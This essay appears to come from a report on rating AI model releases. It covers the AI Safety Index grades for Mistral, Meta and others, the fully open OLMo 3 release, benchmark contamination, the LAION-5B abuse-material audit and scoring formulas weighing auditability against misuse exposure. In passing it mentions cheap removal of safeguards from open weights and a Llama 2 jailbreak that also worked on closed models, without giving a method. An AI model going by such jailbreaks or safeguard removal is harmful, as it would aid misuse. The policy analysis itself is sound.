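| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Private | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| Grok 4.3 | Private | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
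| Qwen3.6 Max | Private | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| GLM 5.1 | Open | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Open | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

HELM Safety combines five tests of harmful behaviour, one of which may be unfair to Mistral. Mistral scored 0.14 on BBQ, a social bias test that requires an exact match with the right answer, so some of its errors could be due to formatting. Gemini scored zero on the same test, but its published average of 0.87 matches its scores only if that zero is excluded. Without BBQ, Mistral would average about 0.8.

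Mistral's AIR-Bench result is harder to explain away. The benchmark contains 5,694 requests that a model should refuse, and Mistral's model refused 40% of them. Z.ai's open-weight GLM 5.1 refused 94%, more than any closed model in the table, so a developer can publish weights and still score well.

Many people will run the model without adding their own controls, so the safety training in the weights is the only protection they have. Mistral could argue that it leaves refusals to its customers on purpose, since a bank and a security firm need different rules. That is a fair point about businesses that add their own controls.

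Comparing companies also weakens Mistral's objection. Z.ai released its frontier weights and scored well above xAI, which kept its own private. Reviewers failed xAI on Current Harms after users of its Grok chatbot generated sexualised images on a huge scale, including images of children. Z.ai also scored within 0.01 of Alibaba Cloud, which keeps its flagship model's weights private. Neither company has published a safety framework. The comparison is imperfect because Z.ai answered the survey and Alibaba didn't, but such a small gap makes a large penalty for open weights seem unlikely.

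The fine-tuning indicator could also have lowered Mistral's overall score by only a limited amount, because it falls under Current Harms, one of six domains. If reviewers had raised Mistral's F in that domain to Z.ai's C-, which is worth 1.7 points, its overall score would have risen by at most 0.28, to 0.61. Mistral would then have ranked ahead of DeepSeek but behind xAI, and its overall grade would still have been a failing one.

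Mistral is also less open than its statement suggests. According to the institute's list of incidents, hackers stole 450 repositories of its proprietary source code and training data in 2026 and threatened to leak them. Mistral confirmed a breach but said its core systems were unaffected. Mistral withholds its training data, which limits the independent scrutiny it recommends.

### Why the size of the effect is unknown

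Nobody outside the panel can tell how much releasing a model's weights changed any grade. Each reviewer gives a single letter grade for a whole domain, and the institute doesn't set how much each indicator within it counts. It also keeps individual grades confidential, and not every reviewer grades every domain.

Imagine an open-weight company that deserves an F (0) for protecting safeguards, an A (4.0) for privacy and a C (2.0) for everything else in Current Harms. Two reviewers could read the same evidence and reach very different grades:

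| Reviewer's main concern | Weight on safeguards | Weight on privacy | Weight on the rest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 30% | 5% | 65% | 1.5 |
| Privacy | 5% | 30% | 65% | 2.5 |

The published average would be 2.0, the same as if both reviewers had ignored weight release. With a different mix of reviewers, the same company could get a noticeably lower or higher grade. Axios notes that several panel members are well known for their concern about advanced AI. They may therefore worry more about misuse than about private hosting, but their individual grades are confidential, so readers can't check this.

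The argument for discretion is that experts can recognise what matters in a particular case better than a formula can. A reviewer could decide, for example, that releasing a weak model's weights does little harm. This would have much the same effect as the repair to AI Lab Watch, but readers couldn't tell whether any reviewer had done it. AI Lab Watch was easier to correct. When a reader asked for a way to change its weightings, Stein-Perlman offered to make a spreadsheet, which would let anyone remove a criterion they rejected and recalculate the scores.

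The previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) advised Meta to take "a more cautious stance toward releasing model weights". The 2026 edition made no recommendation about weights to Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek or Mistral. It advised Mistral to publish a framework, take existential safety seriously and improve its benchmark results. Its summary of reviewers' comments on Current Harms doesn't mention weight release either, and concentrates on benchmarks, military use, and deaths and other harms linked to chatbots.

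Between the two editions, Meta replaced the open-weight Llama 4 with the closed Muse Spark as its flagship, which is the closest thing to an experiment on whether open weights lower a company's score. Meta's overall score rose from 1.10 to 1.32, but its grade for Current Harms, the domain where closing the weights should have helped most, fell from D+ to D-. The gains came from Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks, Governance and Accountability, and Information Sharing. Meta also answered the survey for the first time in 2026.

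This comparison is imperfect because the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use to Current Harms in 2026, and the panel's membership changed slightly. Reviewers also criticised Meta's record on child safety, which included a $375 million jury verdict. Meta's grade might have been even lower if its flagship had stayed open. But Z.ai's grade in the same domain rose from D to C- while its weights stayed public, so any penalty for open weights was small enough for other changes to outweigh it.

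### Private flagships and open older models

Five of the six companies with private flagships have published the weights of other models:

| Company | Private flagship | Models with published weights |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | gpt-oss |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemma family, including Gemma 4 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | Llama family, including Llama 4 Maverick |
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen 3.5 Max | Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 series |
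| xAI | Grok 4.2 | Grok 1 |

In its evidence on fine-tuning, the institute mentions these releases but lists each company's frontier weights as protected. It also describes the older models unevenly. It notes that the open Llama, Qwen and Grok models have no tamper-resistant safeguards, but doesn't say whether gpt-oss or Gemma has any. A reviewer skimming the entries could conclude that OpenAI and Google had solved a problem that the other companies hadn't.

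"Frontier" in these entries means a company's own best model, which may be weaker than another company's second best. Suppose developer A's best model scores 80 on a hacking test, and A keeps its weights private but releases the weights of a model that scores 70. Developer B releases the weights of its best model, which scores 60. The index would record protected frontier weights for A and released frontier weights for B, even though A's released model would be more useful to an attacker.

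This is close to the actual situation. The institute kept DeepSeek in the index even though DeepSeek had no model in the top ten when it chose the companies. Mistral is probably included because of a rule requiring at least one European company. A better indicator would measure how capable a developer's strongest downloadable model is and what it adds to the risk from models that people can already get. That would also bring the index closer to the capability threshold in the AI Lab Watch repair.

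The Future of Life Institute wants the index to put reputational pressure on companies, so it makes sense to grade the developer, but someone choosing a model to download needs a grade for that model. Alibaba's strong benchmark results come from Qwen3.6 Max, whose weights are private, so they don't show that the downloadable Qwen models refuse harmful requests equally well. OpenAI's overall score mostly reflects what the company does with models on its own servers and is a poor guide to the safety of gpt-oss.

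Grading only the flagship also gives companies an easy way to look safer. A developer could keep its newest model private for a few months and release its weights when a successor is ready, so that its flagship's weights are always protected. The delay would have some value because it gives outsiders time to find problems and prepare defences. But within months, people would be able to download the model that the developer had earned credit for protecting.

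### Two entries for Meta that don't match

The institute's evidence on Meta appears inconsistent, unless the entries refer to different models or dates. Under "Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning", it lists Muse Spark's weights as protected. Under "User Privacy", the row on whether frontier weights are available for private hosting seems to be marked "Yes" for Meta.

The private-hosting row appears to have only eight answers for nine companies, so matching answers to companies takes some inference. The answers fit if they follow the usual order and Mistral's is missing. The previous edition covered eight companies, without Mistral, when Meta's flagship was still Llama 4. Staff most likely carried the row over from that edition without updating it.

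The fine-tuning entry is the correct one for June 2026, when Muse Spark's weights were private. A reviewer who accepted both entries would have given Meta credit for keeping its flagship's weights private and for letting people download them. The error probably made little difference to the D-, which had more to do with child safety. None of the four benchmark sets had a result for Muse Spark, so reviewers had less evidence about its behavior than for any other company's flagship. If Meta had published the weights, the benchmark teams could have run the tests themselves.

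## OLMo 3: does each extra component make a release safer?

The AI Safety Index grades whole companies, so it can't show which parts of a release help or harm safety. OLMo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a good case to study because Ai2 published almost everything it used to build the models. Each component helps both people who want to check a model and people who want to misuse it, but the balance varies a lot between components.

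### What Ai2 released

Ai2 published OLMo 3 on 20 November 2025 with 7 billion and 32 billion parameter versions, and added the stronger OLMo 3.1 models in December. Ai2 doesn't appear to have released a successor by November 2026, although it announced new software for training larger models in October.

The release covers what Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, call the "model flow", meaning every stage, checkpoint, dataset and dependency:

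| Component | What Ai2 published |
|---|---|
| Weights | Base models, "Think" models that write out their reasoning, and "Instruct" models that answer directly |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Snapshots from each stage of training |
| Training data | The pre-training mix of about 6 trillion tokens, the larger pool it came from, and the data for every later stage |
| Training code | Programs for pre-training and post-training, and for cleaning the data |
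| Evaluation code | A suite of tests, and a tool for removing test questions from training data |
| Documentation | A technical report and training logs |

Ai2's release announcement, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes the datasets as free of licence restrictions. However, Artificial Analysis deducted points for an attribution requirement when it gave OLMo 3 an openness score of 89, its joint highest.

The OLMo 3 models are small compared with frontier models. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of training the 32-billion-parameter Think model at about $2.75 million, excluding the research that led to the final recipe. By the usual estimate, pre-training took about 10^24 calculations, a tenth of the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk.

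### Weights

An auditor with the weights can run any test they have the resources for, inspect the model's internal activity, and retrain it to see how its behavior changes. The *Public Safety* chapter of the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's (NTIA) 2024 report on open-weight models concludes that weights alone aren't enough for exhaustive testing but that most useful testing requires them.

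Someone who wants to misuse a model can remove the safeguards trained into its weights with far less money and skill than training a new model would take. One capable team can then upload the altered version for people who couldn't have made it themselves.

Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They are not frontier models, so a rater can't assume that only the most capable models are dangerous to release.

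Research on open weights can also affect closed models. According to NTIA, a way around Llama 2's safeguards also worked on GPT-4 and Claude. The discovery helps their developers fix the weakness but also helps anyone who wants to exploit it before it is fixed.

People also need hardware to use the weights. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani et al., 2025) estimates that the chips for running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B cost at least $200,000. The OLMo 3 models can run on anything from a laptop to a research cluster, which lets many more people audit or misuse them.

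Publishing a model's other components doesn't make its weights behave more safely. In Ai2's own tests, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 Instruct scored 87.3 for safety, while Apertus 8B, another fully open model, scored 72.2. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 Think scored 68.8, almost the same as Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3 32B at 69.0. Ai2 tested all four models unmodified, so the scores don't show how the models would behave with their safeguards removed.

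### Intermediate checkpoints

Checkpoints let an auditor find out when a model acquired an ability or a bias, and compare its behaviour before and after safety training. They also help researchers work out why a training method succeeds.

Researchers had mostly studied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, on open-weight models whose earlier training data was secret. If that data contained the test questions, a model's test score could rise even when the rewards were meaningless. Ai2 released RL-Zero, a version of OLMo 3 that applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Ettinger and colleagues removed overlaps between its reinforcement learning data and the earlier training data, so researchers can measure the effect of the rewards more reliably.

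A checkpoint from before post-training is easier to misuse because it has little or no safety training to remove. Releasing it adds little risk when the final weights are also public, because people can remove the safeguards from those anyway.

Publishing checkpoints could become riskier if developers find a durable safeguard that they apply late in training, because misusers could start from an earlier checkpoint that lacks it. Removing dangerous material from the data before training avoids this problem, because no checkpoint would have learned from it.

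### Training data and the leaked test questions

Ai2's OlmoTrace tool matches a model's output to passages in its training data, so people can see where the model may have learned something. Outside researchers have also used this data to check Ai2's claims.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched OLMo 3's data for benchmark questions. A model trained on these questions can score well without the general ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Developers try to remove exact copies, but Spiesberger and colleagues also looked for "semantic duplicates", which pose essentially the same problem in different words.

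Researchers took all of OLMo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pre-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text. They converted each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning, found the passages closest to each test question, and used another AI model to judge which were duplicates. They checked the model's judgements against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. It missed some duplicates but rarely labelled other pairs as duplicates.

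Every problem in the programming benchmark MBPP had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a harder one. The search also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test, which consists of logic puzzles, in the reinforcement learning data for OLMo 3 Instruct. Ai2 has since fixed this error.

To measure the effect of duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on rewritten versions of some questions from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and tested them on the others. At a realistic rate of duplication, scores on the unseen questions rose by 10 to 11 percentage points. Across the benchmarks they tried, the gains mostly didn't extend to related tests. They found no MuSR duplicates in OLMo 3's data, so the experiment shows how large the effect can be but not how much any of OLMo 3's published scores are inflated.

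Ai2 had reported a ZebraLogic score of 32.9 for the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, against 25.4 for Qwen 3 8B without reasoning. The leaked puzzles make that lead hard to interpret. Qwen's training data may also contain leaked puzzles, but outsiders can't search it because Alibaba hasn't published it. A rater who deducts points for every known fault would therefore penalise Ai2 for a fault that people could find because Ai2 published its data.

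This audit covered tests of ability, not safety, but the same search could show whether a developer had trained a model on a safety benchmark's questions. Such training would make the model's refusals look more reliable than they are.

Publishing text from the public web gives fairly little help to people who want to misuse it, since most of it is available elsewhere, although a cleaned collection saves them work. The danger is greater when a dataset gathers personal information or rare technical material in one place. Ai2 published both its pre-training mix and the pool it was drawn from, but the pool had already been cleaned, so comparing the two wouldn't recover what the cleaning removed.

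### The LAION-5B audit

LAION, a German non-profit, published LAION-5B, one of the best-known open datasets for training image generators. It listed about 5.8 billion links to web images, with accompanying text. Stability AI funded its development, and developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion.

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding many hundreds of known instances of child sexual abuse material in the dataset, along with new ones that outside organisations verified (Thiel 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*).

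Thiel's team relied mainly on digital fingerprints of images that child-protection organisations had already identified. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* says that the researchers didn't view any abuse images. They reported matches to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where possible.

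LAION took the dataset down on 19 December. According to LAION (2024), Thiel's findings included 1,008 live links, or 0.000017% of the dataset. Over the following months, LAION compared the dataset with millions of fingerprints from the Canadian centre and the UK's Internet Watch Foundation, and with others from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008; many of the rest were probably dead. It published a cleaned version on 30 August 2024.

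LAION argues that open datasets are the safest kind because anyone can inspect and improve them. Thiel, however, thought a scrape of the whole internet should have stayed within a research operation, if anyone made it at all. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) quotes Thiel as saying that nobody should have open-sourced it "without a lot more rigorous attention".

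Good evidence supports both views. LAION had filtered the dataset before publishing it, but outsiders found the material its filters had missed. Publication also spread that material. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset would have illegal images unless they had taken extraordinary precautions. LAION could only urge people with old copies to delete or clean them.

The audit was also informative about a closed model, because Google had confirmed using LAION data for the first version of its Imagen image generator. Outsiders couldn't have examined Imagen in the same way. If Google had collected the images privately, the same material might never have been found.

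The audit didn't strictly require a public release, because a trusted organisation with confidential access could have run the same fingerprint checks. That would have avoided distributing the links, but LAION would have had to invite the organisation, whereas an auditor can check public data without the developer's permission.

Finding the material didn't undo its effects on models already trained on it. According to Fortune (2023), the Stanford group thought the images probably influenced AI tools' ability to generate harmful output. Its report recommended that people stop distributing models trained on LAION-5B where feasible. Runway, an AI company, later removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face.

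LAION also complained that it learned of the findings from a journalist only a day before the report came out. The complaint is fair, because earlier private notice would have let LAION act before the problem became public. Open data is easier to use safely when its publisher and its auditors have already agreed on how to report something dangerous.

### Training code and documentation

Code lets an auditor check whether a procedure works as well as its developer thinks. Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced Ai2's process for removing test questions from training data and ran it on the duplicates they had found. It removed 5.83% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.10% of the MBPP ones. Other developers' published methods did about as badly, and none removed more than 6.5%.

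Training code is of little use to someone who wants to misuse it but can't afford the chips to run it, but a well-funded group could use it to train a different model. Ai2 made its reinforcement learning four times more efficient, and anyone can now apply the same improvements to a more capable or more harmful model. The risk of publishing code therefore depends on more than how capable the released model is.

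Solaiman and colleagues point out that code is largely unusable if it depends on private software libraries. Withholding those libraries can obstruct malicious users, but it also stops scientists from reproducing the work.

Documentation usually has the best balance of benefit to risk. Auditors can use it to see what the developer claims and where to look for mistakes, and a developer can publish it without releasing a working model. Poor documentation also holds back safety research. Casper and colleagues note that model cards often omit how much data a developer filtered out or how much computing power the filtering took. Without these details, it is hard to tell why filtering dangerous material has worked well for some models and badly for others.

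### Does better scrutiny outweigh the added risk?

Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) argues that people should be able to examine the evidence about a model themselves instead of relying on a developer's assurances. Its examples include research on demographic bias in medical uses of OLMo, the accuracy of models' stated knowledge cutoffs, and how models reason about drug names.

These studies are good evidence that full releases help science, but weaker evidence that such releases prevent serious misuse, which none of the studies was designed to measure.

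Others argue that the risk from releasing weights rises with a model's capability. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, say developers should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced person could make it do after modifying it. They cite research showing that the gap in dangerous capabilities between versions of a model with and without safeguards grows with model size. *Beyond the Binary* warns that publishing weights, data and code together gives attackers more opportunities, and recommends matching openness to demonstrated safety.

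A common reply is that only marginal risk should count. By this standard, the weights of OLMo 3 add very little risk, because in Ettinger and colleagues' own tests, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B performs roughly as well as Qwen 3 32B, which was already public. The data and checkpoints, however, let people do research they can't do on Qwen.

Marginal risk is harder to apply at the frontier because the answer depends on what a model is compared with. In 2024 NTIA judged that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. By July 2025, *Beyond the Binary* had reported that Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4 as potentially high-risk in this area. A rater also has to decide whether a closed model counts as an existing alternative, since misusers can sometimes get around its safeguards.

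The baseline for comparison also changes after every release. Suppose ten successive models each make attacks 3% more likely to succeed than the one before. Each developer could truthfully say that its model added little, but together the ten would raise the success rate by about 34%. A rater can reduce this problem by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available two years earlier.

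Paris and Rismani (2025), in *When Openness Fails*, question whether releasing components has the hoped-for effects. They distinguish the properties of a release, such as available weights, from what people can do with it and from its eventual effects. In their fictional example, an organisation publishes a complete model for a minority dialect so that the dialect's speakers can adapt it. The release fails if the speakers can't afford the computing power, don't know that they may modify the model, or can't maintain it.

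The audit of OLMo 3 illustrates such limits. Converting the 260 gigabytes of text took about two days on eight high-end chips, and the search covered only 1% of the pre-training data. An openness index gives full credit for publishing a dataset whether outsiders have examined all of it or none. Paris and Rismani don't offer a way to score actual effects, but a rater could at least record which outside audits have been done and whether the developer fixed the problems they found.

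### What the framework and the list of open problems recommend

Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models. The framework, published in November 2026, covers only models with near-frontier capabilities, which are much more powerful than OLMo 3.

Before releasing such a model, a developer should try to remove its safeguards, measure what the altered version can do, and compare the results with what existing models and tools offer. Tse and colleagues recommend the most thorough testing, including outside audits, for models more capable than the best closed models. They recommend standard tests for models that match the best closed models and simpler checks for those well below them.

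The developer then assigns the model to one of three zones:

| Zone | Risk, including from modified versions | Recommended release |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable | Publish the weights, with documentation and channels for feedback |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further protections | Release in stages, or restrict access to approved researchers and users |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend the release and reassess |

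Tse and colleagues want stricter limits on dangerous capabilities for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a developer can't add monitoring later. They cite Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Z.AI first let approved security partners test the model, then widened access and added an API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

The framework leaves a lot to judgement because it has no numerical formula for combining the likely users, the setting, the model's capabilities and society's ability to cope with harm. Z.AI also helped write rules that it would apply to its own products. A rater should therefore give credit for publishing test results and explaining the decision, not just for adopting the framework.

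Casper and colleagues describe 16 unsolved technical problems in five areas: filtering training data, making safeguards harder to remove, testing modified models, releasing models in stages, and tracking copies after release. They recommend openness about methods and evaluations, and progress on these problems depends partly on that openness.

Much about filtering training data is still uncertain. One method used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering seems to work better for whole fields of science than for general behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. It may be especially difficult in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

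These unsolved problems limit how far anyone can rely on the framework's zones. A developer can put a model in the green zone only if it can estimate how dangerous the model would be after modification, and Casper and colleagues list better tests for this among the open problems. When the estimate is very uncertain, releasing in stages is safer than publishing the weights immediately, because the developer can still decide against publishing them.

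### How the scoring rule changes the ranking

The same facts can support different rankings, depending on how a rater combines auditability with exposure to misuse. Suppose a rater scores three kinds of release from 1 to 5 on each. The numbers are invented:

| Release | Auditability (A) | Exposure (R) |
|---|---|---|
| API-only | 1 | 1 |
| Weights-only | 2 | 4 |
| Fully open | 5 | 4 |

The fully open release has the same exposure to misuse as the weights-only one if the data, code and checkpoints give misusers nothing important beyond the weights.

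A rater could score auditability alone, subtract exposure from it, or subtract exposure multiplied by a weight, c, for how much the exposure matters. The weight might be 0.2 for a weak model that adds little to existing risks and 2 for a frontier model.

| Release | A | A − R | A − 0.2R (weak model) | A − 2R (frontier model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API-only | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | −1 |
| Weights-only | 2 | −2 | 1.2 | −6 |
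| Fully open | 5 | 1 | 4.2 | −3 |

If only auditability counts, the fully open release ranks first and the API-only release last. The order is the same for the weak model. Subtracting the full exposure score moves the API-only release ahead of the weights-only release, and for the frontier model the API-only release ranks first.

Publishing only the weights beats keeping them behind an API when 2 − 4c is greater than 1 − c, or when c is below 1/3. A fully open release beats the API when 5 − 4c is greater than 1 − c, or when c is below 4/3.

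The fully open release always scores three points more than the weights-only one, because it has the same exposure and more auditability. Under these assumptions, a developer that has decided to publish its weights should publish everything else too, though this doesn't mean that it should publish the weights in the first place.

The assumption of equal exposure may be wrong. The code might help someone train a more dangerous model, or the data might contain hazardous material. If the fully open release has an exposure of 5, its score becomes 5 − 5c, while the weights-only score is still 2 − 4c. The fully open release then falls below the weights-only one when:

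5 − 5c < 2 − 4c, so c > 3

At c = 2, the fully open release still scores slightly higher, at −5 against −6. At c = 4, it scores lower, at −15 against −14. The two releases tie when c equals the extra auditability divided by the extra exposure, which here is 3 / 1 = 3. If the other components added only half a point of exposure, c would have to exceed 6 for the fully open release to score lower.

The higher exposure also hurts the fully open release relative to the API-only release. The two now tie at c = 1, and the API-only release is ahead when c is greater than 1.

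This comparison leaves out other options. Suppose a developer keeps the weights behind an API but gives independent auditors confidential access to the weights, data and code, for an auditability of 4 and an exposure of 1. With the original numbers, this beats the fully open release whenever c is above 1/3. But an auditability of 4 may be too high, because the developer chooses the auditors and can limit what they publish.

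The formula looks more precise than it is. Doubling the auditability scale would double the break-even value of c without changing anything about the models. c should also fall if equally capable models become common, so a score calculated at release can soon be out of date.

### Publishing two scores instead of one

A rater can avoid choosing a single exchange rate by publishing auditability and exposure separately. Adjusting exposure for capability, as before, gives these results:

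| Release | Auditability | Exposure, weak model | Exposure, frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| API-only | 1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Weights-only | 2 | 0.8 | 8 |
| Fully open | 5 | 0.8 | 8 |

This keeps information that a single total loses. The fully open frontier model had a combined score of −3. A frontier model with an auditability score of 1 and an unadjusted exposure score of 2 would also total −3, although outsiders could check far less of it and people misusing it could do less with it. A scientist choosing a model to study and a government worried about cyberattacks would want to tell the two apart.

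Separate scores also make disagreements easier to locate. Two people might agree that OLMo 3 deserves a 5 for auditability but disagree about how much risk its weights add. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index combine such judgements into one letter grade per domain.

The main disadvantage of using two scores is that they don't produce a ranking. Companies could advertise whichever score makes them look better, and journalists might average the two. Someone deciding whether to release or buy a model still has to weigh the benefits against the risks. A rater could help by showing results for several values of c, or by setting a limit on exposure that no amount of auditability can offset.

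A limit on dangerous capabilities would suit frontier models better than a simple average. If a model could give substantial help with a biological attack, publishing its training data wouldn't make up for that. Below the limit, where a mistake would do less harm, a rater could reward developers for letting outsiders check more of their work.

Two scores are better than one for most purposes, as long as the rater reports safety testing separately, since neither score measures it.
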